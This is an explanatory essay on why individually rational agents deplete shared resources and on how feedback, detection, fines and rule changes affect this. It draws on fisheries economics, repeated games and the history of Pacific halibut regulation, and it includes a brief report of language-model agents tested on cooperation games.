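# When individually rational agents produce collective harm: the roles of feedback, enforcement and changing rules

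## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

People, firms or machines can each make a sensible choice and together produce a result that none of them wanted. Fishing crews that each catch as much as is profitable can deplete the stock they all depend on. Companies that each shorten their safety tests to keep up with a rival can all end up selling riskier products without any of them gaining an advantage. Economists, ecologists and political scientists have written about such situations for almost two centuries. Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

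The agents in these stories are *locally rational*, meaning that each chooses well for its own goal, given what it knows and what it expects the others to do. A locally rational agent need not be greedy. It could be a boat owner feeding a family or software that sets prices for a shop.

People make two claims about locally rational agents who share a resource, a market or a race. The strong claim is that, given time, they will produce collective harm. The conditional claim is that they will do so under certain assumptions, for instance that anyone may use the resource, that nobody can tell who took how much, or that taking too much has no consequences. If the strong claim is right, the only way to prevent the harm is to change what the agents want or take the decision away from them, whereas if the conditional claim is right, it may be enough to make one of the assumptions false.

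"Collective harm" also has two meanings. It can mean an outcome worse for all the agents than one they could have reached together, as when the fishing crews go broke, or an outcome that hurts people outside the group. The second can occur without the first. For example, sellers who keep their prices high do well at their customers' expense. It matters who is hurt, because better cooperation among the agents remedies the first kind of harm and may well cause the second.

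Three further ideas distinguish one case from another. *Feedback* is the way present actions change later conditions, together with what the agents observe of that change. For example, a fishing fleet may be emptying a bay while its captains see only that this week's catch was poor. *Enforcement* is any consequence that an authority or other agents impose for breaking a rule or an expectation, such as a fine or a neighbour's refusal to keep cooperating. *Constraint adaptation* is change in response to a rule, by either the agents or the rule-makers. Agents may obey the rule, hide from inspectors or move to something the rule does not cover, and rule-makers may revise the rule when they see what the agents have done.

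### From Lloyd's pasture to Hardin's commons

William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, posed the problem in an 1833 lecture about cattle. If a farmer's own field has no grass to spare, he gains nothing by adding a cow, because it eats grass his other cows would have eaten. On a common pasture, the same cow eats mostly grass that other people's cattle would have eaten, so he still gains by adding it. Lloyd concluded that a prudent owner would eventually stop adding animals to either kind of pasture, but would stop later on the common.

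A pasture or a fish stock is a *common-pool resource*: many people can use it, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon gave the idea its first widely used mathematical form. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Gordon surveyed Prince Edward Island's fishing industry in 1951 and found that lobster landings had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. Gordon then argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) that most of what people called overexploitation reflected the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", where rent is the income left after all the costs of fishing are paid.

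The model is short enough to solve here. Let $E$ be fishing effort, $P$ the fish population and $L$ the catch. Gordon assumed that $P = a - bL$, so that a larger catch leaves fewer fish, and that $L = cEP$, so that the catch grows with both effort and fish. Let each unit of effort cost $k$, and let fish sell at a price of 1. Eliminating $P$ gives

$$L = \frac{acE}{1+bcE},$$

and the fleet's net income is $L - kE$. A single owner would add effort only until one more unit brought in just what it cost. In an open fishery newcomers look at what the *average* boat earns, and they keep arriving until that average has fallen to cost and the net income is zero. Solving for the two levels of effort shows that the open fishery uses $1 + \sqrt{ac/k}$ times as much effort as the single owner would. Suppose the first boat on an untouched stock would earn nine times its costs, so that $ac/k = 9$. The open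 fishery then puts in four times the effort, lands only a third more fish, leaves a third as many in the water and earns nothing above its costs.

That is collective harm to the fishers themselves, who waste boats and labour, but it isn't collapse. In these equations the catch never falls as effort grows. The model compares equilibria and doesn't describe how the fishery changes over time. According to Parent and colleagues, the biologist Milner Schaefer supplied the population dynamics three years later.

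The phrase "tragedy of the commons" comes from an essay that the biologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968, mainly about human population growth. Hardin's herdsman calculates that adding one more animal gains him nearly +1, since he keeps the proceeds, while his part of the damage is only a fraction of −1, since all the herdsmen share the overgrazing. So he keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Suppose an animal is worth 1 to its owner and does total damage $d$, spread evenly over $n$ herdsmen. The owner gains if $d$ is below $n$, but the group loses if $d$ is above 1. With ten herdsmen, any animal that does damage between 1 and 10 therefore leaves its owner better off and the group worse off.

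Hardin concluded from this that each man is locked into adding animals without limit, and that ruin follows. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin added that this can happen even if most users are not selfish. When one user gains an advantage by taking more than a fair share, others see themselves losing out, and some give up their restraint to get a share before the resource is gone.

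The main objection to Hardin is that he assumed unregulated access and called it a commons. In *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) point out that common property, in law and in custom, belongs to a definite group of co-owners who keep everyone else out. European villages set the dates of the grazing season and let a household graze only as many animals as it could feed through the winter. Where that limit was not enough, they gave each household a quota (for example, one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese). On this account overgrazing did not cause the enclosure of the English commons; the profits of commercial wool had much more to do with it. In *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) add that Hardin assumes away the possibility that herdsmen talk to one another and find ways to cooperate.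 And in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) contrast Hardin's unambiguous prediction with a surprising number of cases in which users had restricted access and made rules for sustainable use. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying cases like these and won a Nobel Prize for that work.

Hardin largely conceded the point. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), he called the omission of the word "unmanaged" the most serious mistake in the essay, and accepted that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves. This makes his claim conditional, but he still held that ruin is inevitable when a commons is unmanaged, which seems too strong. Gordon's open fishery has no management, yet it settles at an equilibrium with a depleted stock and zero profit. Ostrom, as quoted by Frischmann and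 colleagues, wrote that people who decide independently and anonymously, and focus mainly on immediate payoffs, "do tend to overharvest". Lack of management reliably leads to overuse, but whether overuse ends in ruin depends on how the resource responds.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Reducing the story to two agents with two choices makes it easier to see what each assumption contributes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. In the version in *Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006), both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

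If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. A *social dilemma* is a situation like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

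Contributing to a *public good*, a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they contributed, creates the same problem with more players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player game in which each unit a player contributes returns half a unit to every player. Contributing a unit therefore raises the group's total by half a unit but leaves the contributor half a unit worse off. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 units, compared with 1 if no one does, but each player would still end with more by not contributing, whatever the others do.

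The same researchers tested six language models on these games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The models acted as *language-model agents*, which are AI systems built on a large language model that observe, decide and act repeatedly. In single-round play, the models always defected. The researchers then kept the payoffs the same but let the agents play repeatedly, see one another's records, hand the decision to a mediator or sign contracts about side payments. Each arrangement made cooperation a rational choice, and the models cooperated more, though the size of the increase varied widely. Contracts and mediation worked best, while repeated play produced much less cooperation when partners kept changing. This is very direct evidence for the conditional claim, because the models were the same before and after the change.

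Repetition works because today's choice can affect tomorrow's. The *discount factor*, $\delta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there is no next period, or both. If a player values next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's, and the relationship has an 80% chance of surviving until then, the effective discount factor is $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$.

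Suppose both players use a *trigger strategy*: cooperate until you detect a defection, then punish, in this case by defecting for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 every period, worth $2/(1-\delta)$ in total. A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later period, worth $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

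and this simplifies to $\delta \ge 1/2$. The change at that point is abrupt. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, use a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold and note that below one half the only equilibrium is defection in every period, while at one half many others appear.

The argument works only if the game has no known last round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because no later round is left for punishment. Both will therefore defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning is correct but fragile. Fudenberg and Maskin show that if each player assigns even a small probability to the other being "irrational" in the right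 way, a long but finite game can support the same range of average payoffs as an endless one. They also remark that people tend to cooperate in long finite games.

### Patience, detection and fines

So far each defection came to light at once. Suppose instead that it comes to light only with probability $q$, and that otherwise cooperation carries on as if nothing had happened. (With these exact payoffs the injured player would notice getting 0 instead of 2. Think of a fishery with many boats, where a bad week could be somebody's cheating or could be the weather.) A single defection now gains 1 today. With probability $q$ it also costs 1 in every later period, a stream worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$ today. Cooperation therefore holds when $q\delta/(1-\delta) \ge 1$, or

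$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

The required discount factor is the familiar one half when detection is certain, but it rises to 0.8 when the probability of detection is $q = 0.25$. The player's effective discount factor of 0.76 is below that threshold.

An authority can do the same job with a fine, and then patience is unnecessary. Defecting gains 1, and a fine $F$ that falls with probability $q$ costs $qF$ on average, so the fine deters on its own if $F \ge 1/q$. At $q = 0.25$ that means a fine of 4, four times the gain from cheating. When the two kinds of enforcement operate together, and the fine applies to the original breach but not to the retaliation, the condition becomes

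$$q\left(F + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right) \ge 1.$$

That line includes patience, detection and penalty, and more of one makes up for less of another. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which cooperation holds. A zero means the fine is enough to sustain cooperation even when a player cares nothing about the future.

| Chance of detection | No fine | Fine of 1 | Fine of 2 | Fine of 4 |
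|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the bottom row, where only one defection in ten is detected, a fine of 4 barely lowers the patience required, because the chance of detection multiplies every penalty. Constraint adaptation matters for the same reason. Suppose a regulator sets a fine of 4 when inspectors catch a quarter of violations, which is just enough to offset the gain of 1 from cheating. The agents then learn to fish at night, and the detection rate drops to a tenth. The expected fine is now 0.4, so cheating is profitable again until the regulator raises the fine to 10 or finds a way to inspect at night. A calculation with a fixed $q$ describes only one stage of this process.

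Detection can also produce false alarms, and under a trigger strategy a false alarm ends cooperation between players who did nothing wrong. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each round, cooperation lasts about twenty rounds on average. Punishers must also be willing to carry out the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma they are, since defecting is the best reply to a defector anyway. Harsher punishments can sustain cooperation among less patient players, but they usually hurt the punisher as well. Ray works through an example from the economist Dilip Abreu in which two producers earn 10 each by restricting output. If the punishment is a permanent return to ordinary competition, where they earn 7 each, the discount factor must be at least 5/8 to sustain cooperation. If the punishment is a single round in which both producers lose 15, followed by forgiveness, 3/5 is enough. The threat of that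 round is credible because the punishment starts again if either producer refuses to take part.

### The folk theorem

The general result for repeated games is called the "folk theorem" because game theorists knew it informally before anyone published a proof. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives an early version. If players are patient enough, they can indefinitely sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game by threatening to return to that equilibrium after any deviation. The trigger strategy above is an example.

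Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to a wider range of outcomes. Let $g_i$ be player $i$'s payoff in one round, $a_i$ that player's action and $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone else. Then sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium with believable threats, any feasible set of average payoffs $v_i$ such that

$$v_i > \min_{a_{-i}} \max_{a_i} g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

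The right-hand side is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. The result always holds for two players, but for three or more it also requires, roughly, that the group can reward or punish each member separately, so that those who carry out a punishment can be rewarded for it.

In the prisoner's dilemma the right-hand side is 1, because a player can guarantee that much by always defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so good outcomes are possible among entirely self-interested players with no authority over them. This refutes the strong claim as a matter of logic. But payoffs of 1.01 each also exceed 1. So do the payoffs when one player always cooperates and the other defects in two rounds out of five, which average 2.4 for the exploiter and 1.2 for the exploited player. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however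 patient the players are, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The theorem shows which outcomes can last, but not which of them a given pair of players will reach, so it doesn't support the claim that patient agents *will* cooperate.

Cooperation in this sense can harm people outside the group. Ray applies the same reasoning to $n$ sellers of an identical product, where the cheapest seller takes the whole market and sellers with equal prices split it. In a single round, competition drives profits to zero. In the repeated game, a seller can keep the price high and earn $1/n$ of the profit in every round, or undercut the others and earn the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. The high price holds if $\delta \ge 1 - 1/n$, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. The same patience that helps the fishing crews therefore lets sellers overcharge their customers. Keeping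 prices above the competitive level without any agreement is called *tacit collusion*.

Sellers can even get stuck at a price higher than a monopolist would choose. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.75 or more can hold each other to a price so high that their total profit is only half of a monopoly's, which leaves both buyers and sellers worse off than at the monopoly price. Ray states that we have no right to assume the sellers will settle on the equilibrium that is best for them, and that choosing among equilibria takes considerations beyond the idea of equilibrium itself.

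One common way to get a definite prediction is to limit what strategies can depend on. A *Markov strategy* depends only on the present state, such as the size of the fish stock, and not on past actions. Agents who use such strategies can't punish earlier defection, so they can't use trigger strategies. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, where every round is the same, that leaves only permanent defection. But when countries share a fish stock, what one takes today changes what both can catch tomorrow, and even agents who ignore each other's past conduct have to consider that effect.

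## Two countries fishing one stock

Levhari and Mirman worked out the simplest version of this problem in *The Great Fish War* (1980), when countries often disputed fishing rights. Two countries fish the same stock, and the fish they leave in the water produce next year's stock. Each country takes into account what the other will catch and uses a Markov strategy, meaning that its own catch depends only on the current size of the stock.

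The countries in this model know exactly how the fish reproduce and predict each other correctly, so if they still make each other worse off, ignorance can't be the reason. That makes the model a useful baseline for any group that shares a resource, including the AI agents that researchers now put in charge of simulated fisheries.

Let $x$ be the stock at the start of a year and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the two catches. Next year's stock is

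$$x_{\text{next}} = (x - c_1 - c_2)^a, \qquad 0 < a < 1,$$

in units chosen so that an unfished stock settles at 1. A country's payoff in a year is the natural logarithm of its catch, which means that a 10% larger catch is worth the same to a country that lands a lot as to one that lands little. The discount factor is $b$.

### How much each country leaves in the water

Long (2010), in *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*, gives the solution, and the logarithms make it short. Suppose one country takes a share $w$ of this year's stock and the two together leave a share $s$. Leaving 1% less lowers next year's stock by about $a$%, the following year's by $a^2$%, and so on. If both countries take fixed shares from then on, their later catches fall by the same percentages. Discounted, these effects add up to $ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = ab/(1-ab)$. Writing $m$ for $ab$, this year's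 decision contributes

$$\ln w + \frac{m}{1-m}\,\ln s$$

to the country's lifetime payoff. The $\ln w$ is this year's catch and the rest is the effect on all its later ones. The size of the stock has dropped out, so the best share to take is the same whether fish are plentiful or scarce.

A joint manager who splits the catch equally sets $w = (1-s)/2$. Raising $s$ slightly costs $1/(1-s)$ in catch today and gains $m/((1-m)s)$ later, and the two balance at

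$$s = m = ab.$$

A country acting for itself takes the other's share $v$ as given, so that $s = 1 - v - w$. Its best choice satisfies $1/w = m/((1-m)(1-v-w))$, which gives $w = (1-m)(1-v)$. It behaves like a sole owner of whatever the other leaves. When both do this, $v = w$ and

$$w = \frac{1-m}{2-m}, \qquad s = \frac{ab}{2-ab}.$$

With $n$ countries the same step gives $w = (1-m)(1-(n-1)w)$, and they leave

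$$s = \frac{ab}{n-(n-1)ab}.$$

The two-country result also equals $ab(1-w)$, and the factor $1-w$ explains the harm. A country that leaves fish in the water knows that its rival will take a share $w$ of whatever they grow into, so it counts only the remaining $1-w$ as the benefit of leaving them.

A comparison in Long's survey supports this reading. If each country treats the other's future catches as a fixed schedule that doesn't respond to the stock, models like this one have equilibria with no waste. But a country that finds more fish than it planned for will want to catch more than its schedule allows, and its rival knows that.

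### The loss in numbers

If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, then $m = 0.45$. The joint manager leaves 45% of the stock each year, while two competing countries leave $0.45/1.55$, or 29%. If $s$ is the share left, the stock $x$ is steady when $x = (sx)^a$, or $x = s^{a/(1-a)}$. At $a = 0.5$ the exponent is 1, so the steady stock equals the share left.

| Countries | Steady stock (= share left) | Total yearly catch | Catch per country | Catch per country under joint management |
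|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.168 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 0.121 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.025 |

Two competing countries take 71% of the stock every year where the joint manager takes 55%, and they land a sixth less fish. Ten countries take 92% of the stock and land 28% of what joint management would give them. This is collective harm to the countries themselves. (The joint manager isn't maximising the catch either. The largest sustainable catch is 0.25, at a stock of 0.5, and the manager stops slightly short of it because of impatience.)

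Competition reduces catches only after a delay, which the steady figures do not show. Suppose the two countries have been cooperating, the stock is at 0.45, and both switch to competition. Each country's catch rises from 0.124 to 0.160 in the first year and is still 0.128 in the second. It drops below the cooperative level in the third year, to 0.115, and then declines towards 0.103. Even with the early gains included and the later losses discounted, the switch is as bad for each country as losing about 10% of its catch every year. Moving from competition to joint management is worth the same to each country as a permanent 11% increase in its catch.

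However, the model's growth rule prevents the stock from collapsing. With $a = 0.5$, a remnant of 0.0001 grows to 0.01 within a year, a hundredfold increase. Because the modelled stock can recover from any remnant, however small, it survives any finite number of competing countries. The positive stocks in the table are therefore not evidence that real stocks would survive.

*The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk* (Walker, Weikard and Richter, 2015) adds the risk of collapse. It cites a count of 366 fishery collapses between 1950 and 2000. In its model, the stock may disappear permanently in any year, and the risk grows as the countries leave fewer fish. In the main case, leaving a tenth of the unfished stock means a 10% chance of collapse that year, and leaving a hundredth makes collapse certain. If the fish breed slowly and the countries are impatient, their best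 response can be to catch everything at once, before the stock disappears anyway. This holds under a wider range of conditions when the countries compete than when they cooperate.

Walker and colleagues then asked whether an agreement among all the countries would survive, meaning that no member gains by leaving while the others go on managing their catch jointly. When they compared only the long-run outcomes, the danger of collapse greatly helped to hold the agreement together. If one departure would wipe out the stock, no country wants to leave, however many members there are. But a country that leaves also earns something while the stock is running down. Once the researchers counted those earnings, the agreement survived only between two countries, and only with patient members and slow-growing fish. The earnings remove most of the deterrent, so analyses that compare only steady states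 seem likely to overstate how stable such agreements are.

### Other Markov equilibria

In the solution above, each country takes a constant share of the stock, however large the stock is. The definition of a Markov strategy doesn't require this. A country could, for instance, fish lightly while the stock is above some level and heavily once it drops below that level.

Allowing such strategies changes the prediction considerably. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterised all the Markov equilibria of games of this type, meaning equilibria in which countries react only to the stock. They found an example in which the countries leave *more* fish than a joint manager would. They also proved that every Markov equilibrium is inefficient, though the inefficiency need not take the form of overfishing.

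Sorger (1998), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, studied a related model and found infinitely many Markov equilibria when the resource is productive enough. All of these equilibria eventually overexploit the resource, but some keep the stock close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time first. Everyone fishing as hard as possible can also be an equilibrium, for example when there are enough players.

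Agents with no memory can still hold each other to some restraint, because the stock partly reflects past catches and is lower if somebody took too much. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) use this idea in a model of countries that invest in a shared public good, with climate change as their example. The equilibrium in which behaviour varies smoothly with the state of the world is worse for everyone than any other equilibrium. The best steady states, where they exist, rest on strategies that work much like triggers, because a departure from the steady state sets off a sharp change in what everyone does. The distinction between Markov and history-dependent strategies is therefore less sharp than it looks. A Markov strategy can respond to damage, but not to who caused it, and it can't distinguish cheating from a bad breeding season that left the same number of fish.

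Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the Sustainability of a Common Property Resource*, prove that practically any path of resource use, sustainable or not, is a Markov equilibrium of some game that meets the usual assumptions of economics. The only condition on the path is that a small change in today's stock can't produce an arbitrarily large change in tomorrow's. They also describe earlier work in which competing users preserve a resource that a joint owner would have chosen to exhaust.

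This is a good reply to the claim that sharing a stock must lead to ruin, but we can learn little from it about any particular fishery. Akao and Sorger start with a path and then choose preferences for the players that make it an equilibrium. For erratic paths, the players have to be very impatient. One of their examples, a path that can fluctuate chaotically, requires a discount factor of about 0.011.

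Harvesting costs and the number of users narrow down the possible outcomes more usefully. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2018), in *Harvesting the Commons*, studied a large population harvesting a shared resource at a cost. If the population is small relative to the cost of harvesting, users won't destroy an unmanaged commons and may even harvest it as a joint manager would. Larger populations can destroy it. The many possible outcomes that Akao and Sorger describe also apply to fixed groups of users, not to open fisheries like Gordon's. The table above likewise assumes a fixed group, in which ten countries do badly but no others can enter.

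### Remembering who did what

If the countries can react to past behaviour, they can use the trigger strategies of repeated games. Cowens and Lewis (1982), in *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution*, applied the idea to this setting soon after Levhari and Mirman's article came out. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, analysed agreements that rest on the threat of returning to memoryless play.

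With the numbers used so far, the agreement gives each country 27.5% of the stock every year. If either takes more, both go back to the Markov share of 35.5% for ever. The best a cheater can do in one year, against a partner who is keeping to the agreement, is to take $(1-m)(1+m)/2$ of the stock, or 39.9%. That is $1+m = 1.45$ times its agreed share. The formula for the value of a year's decision gives the gain from one year of cheating, after subtracting the damage to the cheater's own later catches:

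$$G = \ln(1+m) + \frac{m}{1-m}\ln\frac{1+m}{2}.$$

The loss in each later year, once the agreement has collapsed, is

$$L = \ln\frac{2-m}{2} + \frac{m}{1-m}\ln(2-m).$$

Cooperation holds if the discounted losses are at least as large as the gain, that is, if $\frac{b}{1-b}L \ge G$. At $b = 0.9$ the losses are 0.933 and the gain is only 0.108. At $b = 0.6$ the losses are still larger, 0.097 against 0.078, but at $b = 0.5$ they are smaller, 0.053 against 0.066. The two are equal at a discount factor of about 0.55, which does not require much patience. Above that level, the same two self-interested countries can achieve the joint manager's outcome with no authority over them.

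Adding more countries makes little difference to the threshold. The same calculation gives about 0.62 for ten countries, and the threshold approaches two thirds as the number grows without limit. Ten sellers needed 0.9 to keep their price high, but ten fishing countries need less because competition among ten is much worse than competition between two. The threat of returning to competition therefore grows along with the temptation to break the agreement.

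That result depends heavily on the logarithm, which assigns a tiny catch a disastrously low value. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, modelled countries that care about profit. Retaliation can at worst eliminate that profit, so a country with a small share of the cooperative profit has little to lose. Hannesson found that, for highly mobile fish and reasonable discount rates, only a fairly small number of countries can sustain cooperation, and that this number is sensitive to costs. His model seems the safer guide to real fisheries, since fleets can leave a fishery that is no longer profitable.

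The calculation also assumed that a breach comes to light within a year. Suppose it takes $k$ years, and the honest country goes on taking its agreed share in the meantime. The cheater then gains $G$ in each of those $k$ years before the losses start, and cooperation requires

$$b^k \ge \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

At $b = 0.9$ the right-hand side is 0.511, so the agreement survives a delay of six years ($0.9^6 = 0.53$) but not seven ($0.9^7 = 0.48$).

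Jess Benhabib and Roy Radner treated delay more generally, and Radner (1989), in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory*, summarises their model. Two players draw on a productive asset that grows by itself, such as a fish stock or a company whose owners and unionised workers both take money out of it. Each player's payoff is the discounted total of what that player takes. The efficient plan is to take nothing until the asset reaches a certain size, then take exactly its growth. The threat behind the plan is that both will strip the asset as fast as they can. For any given discount rate, the threat sustains the efficient plan from every starting stock if the delay in detection is short enough, and from none if the delay is long enough.

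In between, the result depends on how much stock is left. The players may be able to cooperate efficiently only above some critical stock, probably because a depleted stock would require both to wait a long time without any gain. Below that level, they can sometimes follow an inefficient path on which the stock still grows, then switch to the efficient plan once it reaches the critical level. Rustichini (1992), in *Second Best Equilibria for Games of Joint Exploitation of a Productive Asset*, proved that even when full efficiency is out of reach, the players always have a best outcome they can sustain, and that the same threat of fastest extraction is enough to sustain it.

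Levhari and Mirman's equations don't show this dependence on the starting point, because the stock drops out of every decision. If Benhabib and Radner's version is nearer the truth, the timing of an agreement matters a great deal. Countries that could have cooperated while the stock was healthy may, after some years of competition, no longer be able to make believable promises to limit their catch.

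### Whether anyone would carry out the punishment

A return to Markov play is credible in the same sense as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, since each country is giving its best reply to the other. But it hurts both countries every year, and both know they could drop the punishment and go back to the agreement. If they would do so, the threat of punishment doesn't deter cheating. Cave therefore asked which agreements survive when the countries may renegotiate to their mutual benefit. He concluded that threats can still make everyone better off, but that repeated or severe breaches limit how much cooperation is possible.

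Shortening the punishment reduces the problem. At $b = 0.9$, a single year of competition isn't enough to deter cheating, because the cheater loses 0.093 from it but gains 0.108 by cheating. Two years are enough, because the loss rises to 0.177. The countries would still gain by forgiving at once and skipping those two years, but only about a fifth as much as they would gain by skipping a punishment that lasts forever.

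A better design makes the injured country gain from the punishment. Suppose that in the year after a breach the cheater takes only 20% of the stock and the other country takes 35%, and that they then return to equal shares. Together they still leave 45%, so the punishment doesn't deplete the stock further. It lowers the cheater's discounted payoff by 0.287, far more than the 0.108 it gained by cheating. If the cheater refuses and takes as much as it profitably can, it gains 0.228 but faces the same punishment a year later, with a loss of 0.287, so it does better to accept. The injured country is better off during the punishment than under the original agreement, so it has no reason to waive it.

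This answers the objection when both countries are patient and each can see how much the other catches. The penance works only because the country that cheated bears it.

### When nobody sees the catches

When only two countries fish a stock, hidden catches need not matter, because each country can work out the other's catch without an inspector. Suppose the stock was 0.45, one country took its agreed 0.124, and the next stock is 0.383 when it should have been 0.45. The two countries together must have left $0.383^2 = 0.147$, so the other country took $0.45 - 0.147 - 0.124 = 0.179$.

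With three or more countries, each can tell from the same sum that somebody took too much, but not who. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) analyses this case. Its players see the total stock but not one another's catches. Fishing gets more expensive as the stock shrinks, and below a certain level it loses money. Because nobody can identify the cheater, the punishment has to fall on the whole group.

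Under their scheme, the players share the efficient catch equally as long as the stock is where it should be. If the stock is too low, everyone overfishes for one year, so heavily that they all lose money, and then they let the stock recover and resume cooperation. They overfish just enough that the losses of the bad year exactly cancel the discounted profits of the recovery. A cheater can therefore expect future profits to total zero, which is the harshest believable threat, since a player can always get zero by staying in port. Each player goes along with the bad year because cooperation resumes only after it, and if anyone holds back, the punishment starts again.

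Tarui and colleagues argue that this arrangement resists renegotiation much better than a permanent breakdown does. Everyone would want to change the plan only in the year right after the breach, when people are probably angry enough to stick to it. They concede that it's questionable whether real users would go as far as the scheme requires.

A larger group makes cheating more tempting, because each member gets a smaller share of the cooperative profit, but it also makes the punishment easier to sustain. If one of three players refuses to join in the overfishing meant as punishment, the other two may not deplete the stock enough to make fishing unprofitable, and the third can then gain by refusing. In a numerical example with a discount factor of 0.9, four players can sustain the punishment but three cannot. Beyond four, extra players make cooperation harder because each member's share shrinks.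 Fast-growing fish also make the punishment harder to sustain, since the stock may stay profitable even while the group is trying to deplete it. When catches are visible, by contrast, faster growth favours cooperation.

All of this assumes that fish reproduce at a predictable rate. In a real sea, a stock may be 15% below expectations because one of the two countries took 45% more than its share, or because the water was too warm. Radner points out that with a strict test, a false alarm is certain to trigger a permanent punishment eventually. A temporary punishment reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it.

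A tolerant test also has a drawback, because the countries can adapt to it. Suppose they agree to overlook any stock within 5% of the target. In a normal year, one country can then catch 16% more than its share without the stock failing the test. If both do so, the stock fails, and each can truthfully say that its own excess was within the margin.

In models without noise, sufficiently patient players can always reach an efficient outcome. With noise, Radner reports, they may stay a fixed distance away from it however patient they are. Roughly, they need different players' misconduct to leave different statistical traces, so that they can tell over time who is responsible, but boats that catch the same fish from the same stock leave much the same trace.

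Radner found that when two identical business partners split a noisy output equally and can respond to each other very quickly, the only equilibrium is one in which they don't cooperate at all. This is probably because output over a very short interval is almost all noise, so a partner who reacts to it is punishing at random. The result is not about fishing fleets, but it suggests that more frequent stock counts would be a poor substitute for knowing how much each boat landed.

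## Fisheries and irrigation systems whose rules changed

Crews off Alaska and British Columbia catch Pacific halibut, a large flatfish, on longlines, which lie along the seabed and carry many baited hooks. Canada and the United States set up a joint commission for the fishery in 1923. The commission knew roughly how much fish came ashore each year, and from 1932 it set a catch limit for each area and closed the season once the fleet reached it. But anyone with a boat could fish, and no boat had its own share of the catch. As in the fish-war model, a crew that left a halibut in the water mostly left it for other crews to catch.

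### From nine months to two days

Crews responded by fishing faster, so the commission closed the season earlier. The table gives the season in the central Gulf of Alaska. The figures up to 1976 come from Skud (1977), in *Regulations of the Pacific Halibut Fishery, 1924-1976*; those for 1982 and 1993 from Gilroy, Forsberg and Clark (1995), in *Changes in Commercial Catch Sampling and Age Determination Procedures for Pacific Halibut*; and the last figure from NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024).

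| Year | Days open | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 268 | Second year of catch limits |
| 1943 | 146 | |
| 1953 | 52 | Many more boats |
| 1957 | 144 | Fishers had agreed to rest between trips |
| 1971 | 178 | |
| 1976 | 96 | Last year of the rest agreement |
| 1982 | 11 | |
| 1993 | 2 | |
| 1995 | 245 | First year of individual quotas |

Between 1933 and 1953 the catch limit for the Gulf rose from 24.3 to 28 million pounds, so a shrinking quota can't explain the first collapse. Over the same period, the amount the fleet landed per open day grew roughly sixfold. According to Kotlarov (2018), in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*, many of the new boats came from the salmon fleet and fished halibut in May and June, before the salmon arrived. The Canadian government also subsidised new vessels.

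In 1956 fishers' unions and boat owners' associations, eventually as many as 18, agreed to slow the race for fish by keeping each halibut boat in port for eight days between trips. A delegate on each boat reported its arrivals and departures. In the area that includes British Columbia and southeastern Alaska, the season grew from 29 days in 1954 to 120 in 1961. The catch limit also rose slightly, and Skud attributes part of the longer season to the agreement.

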